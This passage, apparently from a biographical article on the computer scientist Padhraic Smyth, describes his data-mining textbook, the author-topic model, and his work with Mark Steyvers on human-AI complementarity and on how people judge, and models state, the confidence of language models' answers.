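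Hand and colleagues relied more on testing a model on data not used to fit it. If the butter series had to match the market for another ten years, it would again have only about a one in 840 chance of passing by luck. This works only if the later years aren't used until a series has been chosen. Trying all 1,400 series on both decades and keeping the best would make the second decade part of the search.

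They suggest cross-validation when data are less plentiful. If repeated testing would take too long, a faster option is to penalize a model for its complexity. The Bayesian information criterion takes the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the observed data, and subtracts (d/2) log n, where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of records. The credit card model has three parameters, while a single Poisson distribution has one. With 10,000 customers, the two extra parameters lower the larger model's score by 9.2, so it wins only if it makes the data more than 10,000 times as probable as the single Poisson does.

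The field discussed the problem openly at the 1999 SIGKDD conference, where the economist Halbert White organised a panel on the "dark side" of data mining. Jensen (2000) remarked in *Data Snooping, Dredging and Fishing* that conferences seldom advertise the dark side of their own subject.

### Reception and use

Given these answers, it was fair to ask how data mining differed from statistics. The reviewer for SIAM Review, an applied mathematics journal, thought the authors struggled to separate the two but had written "a fine applied statistics text" (*2002 Reviews*, 2002). That description largely fits the material on scoring models. It fits less well with the chapters on databases and on searching for local patterns, which few statistics textbooks of the time covered. Smyth was not trying to keep statisticians out, and in *Review papers on data mining and statistics* (2001), a note to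 a data mining newsletter, he recommended two papers on what the fields had to offer each other.

In a review for the Journal of the American Statistical Association, excerpted on UC Irvine's *Books* page, Ashish Sanil called the book lucid and "a pleasure to read". In *Data Mining* (2006), an annotated reading list, the statistician Cosma Shalizi reports having taught a data mining course from the book and learned a lot from it.

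Smyth wrote his second textbook, *Modeling the Internet and the Web* (2003), with Pierre Baldi and Paolo Frasconi. It applies probabilistic methods to the internet. Andreas Weigend, then chief scientist at Amazon, recommended it as an introduction to data mining for online business.

Shalizi updated the reading list in June 2025 and still recommended *Principles of Data Mining* for the big picture, though he noted that many of the technical papers further down were now of "merely-historical interest". The five-part scheme still applies to large neural networks. A language model's task is to predict the next piece of text. Its structure is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its score is the probability it gives to the text that follows, and its search method is to adjust the numbers little by little to raise that score. Data management, which researchers once left blank, now takes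 teams of engineers.

Testing on unseen data matters more now, because the number of parameters in a large network is a poor guide to how well it will perform. Such testing is also harder, since a model trained on much of the web may already have seen the test questions in its training data. Of the four conditions from 1996, understandability is the one that large networks meet least well. Donnelley's engineers could read the cause of banding from their decision tree, but nobody can read an explanation from a network's billions of parameters in the same way.

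## Work with Mark Steyvers, and views on trust in AI

Mark Steyvers is a cognitive scientist at UC Irvine who builds mathematical models of how people make decisions. He took his doctorate at Indiana University and has a joint appointment in computer science, according to a short GESDA profile, *Mark Steyvers* (2025). UC Irvine's *Culture of Collaboration Leads to Cutting Edge Work in AI* (2022) dates the start of his work with Smyth only to "decades ago". They were publishing together by 2004, when they introduced the author-topic model with Michal Rosen-Zvi and Thomas Griffiths.

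### Who wrote which word

A topic model treats a document as a mixture of topics, each of which is a list of words with probabilities. In a topic about speech recognition, for example, "speech" might account for 8% of the words and "recognition" for 5%. Earlier topic models took no account of who wrote a document. Rosen-Zvi, Griffiths and colleagues, in *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012), the online version of the 2004 paper, gave every author a personal mix of topics. Their model assumes that each word in a paper comes about in three steps:

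1. Pick one of the paper's authors at random, with equal chances.
2. Pick a topic from that author's mix.
3. Pick a word from that topic.

People don't write this way, but assuming they do lets a program infer the authors' interests from the words. The program first assigns each word to a random topic and a random author of the paper. It then reassigns each word in turn, favouring topics in which the word is common and authors who often use that topic.

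Suppose a paper with two authors contains the word "reward". The word makes up 2% of a topic on learning by trial and error and 0.1% of a topic on statistics. The first author's mix is 60% trial and error and 40% statistics, while the second author's is 10% and 90%. The combination of the first author and trial and error gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.02, or 0.012. The other three combinations get 0.0004, 0.002 and 0.0009, so the program picks the first combination with 78% probability. After 2,000 passes through the collection, it calculates each author's mix from the assignments.

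Rosen-Zvi and colleagues applied the model to 1,740 papers from NIPS, a machine learning conference, and to 162,489 computer science abstracts from the CiteSeer database. One NIPS topic included "policy", "reward" and "agent", and its most likely authors were Singh, Barto and Sutton, who are well known for work on reinforcement learning. About 80 to 90 of the 100 topics were similarly specific. Another topic mostly captured the vocabulary of Geoffrey Hinton's research group, including the word "Hinton". The model could also find authors with similar interests and measure how varied an author's work was. Its weakness is the first step, which gives a student who wrote most of a paper no more credit than a supervisor who wrote a paragraph.

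Smyth and Steyvers worked together on topic models for years. In 2011, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies gave them and David Newman $1.3 million to develop new topic models for searching large amounts of text, according to UC Irvine.

### Why different errors help

Their later work is about how people and machines make judgments, and whether they do it better together. A person and an AI system show *complementarity* when they make better decisions together than either does alone. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) set a stricter test, requiring a person and a machine to outperform both a pair of people and a pair of machines.

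They took 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each with four levels of noise. 145 people made 28,997 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five neural networks, each trained to four different degrees on the distorted images, classified the same pictures.

The two kinds of confidence are hard to compare because a network gives a probability for each of the 16 classes, while a person gives one answer and one rating. Steyvers and colleagues assumed that both come from hidden scores, one for each class, which tend to be higher for the correct class. A network's probabilities show its scores almost directly, but a person's answer and rating give only a rough idea of that person's scores. The program uses images with known answers to estimate how informative each source is and how strongly the two sources' scores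 are correlated. It can then calculate the most probable class for a new image.

Using confidence as well as answers made the human-machine pairs more accurate. At the highest noise level, they were right 63.6% of the time when the program used only their answers, 68.6% when it also used the person's confidence rating, and 70.7% when it used the network's probabilities instead of that rating. With both, plus a correction for each side's typical mistakes, accuracy reached 74.8%.

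The pairs did well because people and networks tend to fail on different images. The correlation between a person's scores and a network's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. The paper's formula for the strength of a pair shows how much this matters:

r² = (h² + m² − 2hmρ) / (1 − ρ²)

Here h and m are the strengths of the two partners, r is the strength of the pair, and ρ is the correlation between the partners' scores. Strength means how far the correct class's score tends to exceed the others, relative to random variation.

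If a person with a strength of 1 is paired with a slightly better person, at 1.05, and their correlation is 0.62, the pair has a strength of 1.14. Pairing the first person instead with a network that is worse than either, at 0.9, but has a correlation of only 0.33 with that person gives 1.17. The network adds more because the second person mostly repeats what the first already knew and fails on the same pictures.

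The formula gives complementarity only if the network's strength is between about 0.79 and 1.39 times the person's, given the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions (0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for pairs of people and 0.71 for pairs of networks). Below this range, a second person is more useful than the network, and above it, a second network is more useful than the person. AlexNet, the weakest of the five networks, sometimes fell below this range, and two people then did better than a person paired with AlexNet.

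### When people make the final decision

Two years later, a much larger body of evidence seemed to point the other way. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, though 0.64 standard deviations better than people working without AI.

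The average conceals a large split. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a set of experiments by Cabrera and others, in which the AI system was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
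|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the machine's answers to reject. If that is right, losses should become more common as AI systems overtake people at more tasks.

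The two studies can be reconciled because they examined different ways of combining human and machine judgments. In the 2022 experiment, a program combined people's answers with the network's, which the people never saw. In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person saw the AI system's output and then made the final decision. A person who has seen the machine's answer may adopt it, and then both make the same errors. Steyvers accepts this limit. TDAI's *Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), which announced his April 2026 talk at Ohio State University, says that gains are often limited when people rely directly on AI advice, because they tend to overestimate its accuracy.

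Newer work supports having a program combine human and machine judgments. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to weight each team member's answer by their confidence. One of its two tasks was predicting the results of neuroscience studies, which language models do better than people. Combining people with one or more machines still consistently improved the team's performance.

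Practice may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Explanations from the AI system were associated with gains when people got this feedback and losses when they did not. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Steyvers has since tested learning directly in an experiment with 200 people, described in the Society for Mathematical Psychology's *Human-AI Interaction* (2026). Over 50 trials, people learned to correct for an AI system that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. Many still struggled when the system's confidence was reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error.

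Results in medicine look better than the meta-analysis would suggest. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits for human-AI teams. But the studies defined success inconsistently and usually measured performance on a single task rather than patient outcomes.

### What people think a language model knows

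Image classifiers output a probability with every answer, but chatbot users normally see only prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a language model's reliability from its prose alone. Smyth was the senior computer scientist on the paper, which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in January 2025.

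The team used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. The first two each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. They then showed each of 301 American participants 40 questions, with the model's answer and usually an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

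They measured calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (percentage points)** | | | |
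| Model's own confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| People, wording matched to confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| People, ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| People, wording matched to confidence | 69% | 65% | 69% |

When people read GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations, their confidence in its answers was off by about 26 points on average, mostly because they trusted it too much. They could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones, although the model's internal probabilities separated them fairly well. "There's a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know," Steyvers told UC Irvine (2025).

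Some of the overconfidence probably comes from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o was right on only 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Participants who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The poor discrimination is harder to explain this way, since a general expectation about accuracy doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

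Across the three models, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Discrimination across the models was 54% for the long explanations and 57% for the briefest replies, which is no real difference.

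The researchers addressed this by matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they used "I am not sure" up to a confidence of 65%, "I am somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "I am sure" above that. As the table shows, people's judgements improved for all three models. This was partly a simulation, because participants saw all three wordings regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers then kept only the cases where the wording and confidence matched. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results. But the benefit didn't depend on this choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 20 points and discrimination was 65%, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

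Participants' better judgement of the model did not improve their own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they gave their answers after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Matched wording did not change this. It could help people recognise a doubtful answer, but they lacked the knowledge to find a better one, which fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

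Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound more confident than their probabilities warrant. Developers train models on human ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed replies. A model also produces its explanation after its answer, so it may generate whatever text best fits that answer, much as people talk up a choice after making it.

### Training models to state their confidence

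All three models, GPT-3.5 (2022), PaLM 2 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024), have since been superseded. In a follow-up, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), Steyvers, Belem and Smyth trained two somewhat newer models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B, to give a numerical confidence with each answer.

The training works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times and find its most common answer.
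2. Calculate the share of replies that agree with that answer.
3. Check how often answers with that level of agreement are actually right.
4. Train the model to give the answer along with that accuracy as its confidence.

If answers that come up nine times out of ten are right only 60% of the time, the model learns to state a confidence of about 60%. Step 3 is essential because a model can make the same mistake every time. Adding it reduced GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error on a set of difficult academic questions from 31 points to 5. Smyth had met a similar problem with the Venus geologists, who could all agree and still be wrong.

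Calibration improved most on new questions of the kinds used in training. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error fell from 75 points to 4. The error fell less on unfamiliar subjects, from 23 points to 18 in medicine and from 33 to 20 in law, and it rose from 10 to 18 on a test built around common misconceptions. The model's accuracy barely changed, as expected, since the training used its own answers whether or not they were right.

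Training a model to state its confidence also did not help it with a closely related task, choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on that choice did not improve its stated confidence either. Training on both tasks worked better, and cut GPT-4.1 mini's error to 15 points in both medicine and law. Steyvers and colleagues infer that the model uses separate routines for the two tasks, so a developer can't assume that a model trained to express doubt in one form will do so in another.

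### Smyth's public views

Smyth raised some of these concerns with a general audience on 3 June 2025, in the lecture that marked his appointment to the Plattner chair. He began by advising caution about AI forecasts, which have often been wrong and promised too much. His history of the field included examples. Excitement about the perceptron, an early learning machine, had faded by the 1970s, and the rule-based systems of the 1980s proved too hard to build by hand on a large scale. Smyth had tried to solve that problem in his thesis.

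According to UC Irvine, he also argued that AI systems and their users are often overconfident about what AI can do. He thought both failed to account for the limits of the systems' data and their failures of common sense. He warned that misusing AI in education could weaken students' ability to engage directly with the world. He urged students to learn about areas of AI beyond deep learning, and to ask why they were using AI as well as whether they could.

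AI has since advanced, and by April 2026 models matched or exceeded people on several benchmarks, according to TDAI's notice of a talk by Steyvers. But Smyth's point about overconfidence still applies. In a July 2026 abstract for the Society for Mathematical Psychology, Steyvers described current AI systems as often miscalibrated, with confidence that is consistently too high or too low.

In November 2025, Smyth and Steyvers announced a four-year, $900,000 grant from the National Science Foundation to study when people can trust AI as an assistant in making decisions. Smyth said in UC Irvine's *Padhraic Smyth Receives $900K NSF Grant for Improving Human-AI Decision-Making* that there had been far less research on AI that complements human expertise than on what AI can do autonomously. The project will develop statistical methods for tracking the abilities of people and AI as they change,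 and algorithms that adjust how the two make decisions together. The researchers plan to test these on tasks such as classifying images, answering questions, tracking moving targets and navigating a simulated environment.

The algorithms will aim for accuracy, but will also take account of whether people find the arrangement fair, feel part of a team and keep a sense of control. In UC Irvine's *Improving human-AI decision-making* (2025), Steyvers said he wanted AI systems to avoid behaviour that undermines collaboration in the long run. However, people may not always protect their own role. In another study he presented in July 2026, participants chose between doing a task themselves and handing it to an AI robot. They considered time and effort, but handed over the task more often than those factors could explain.
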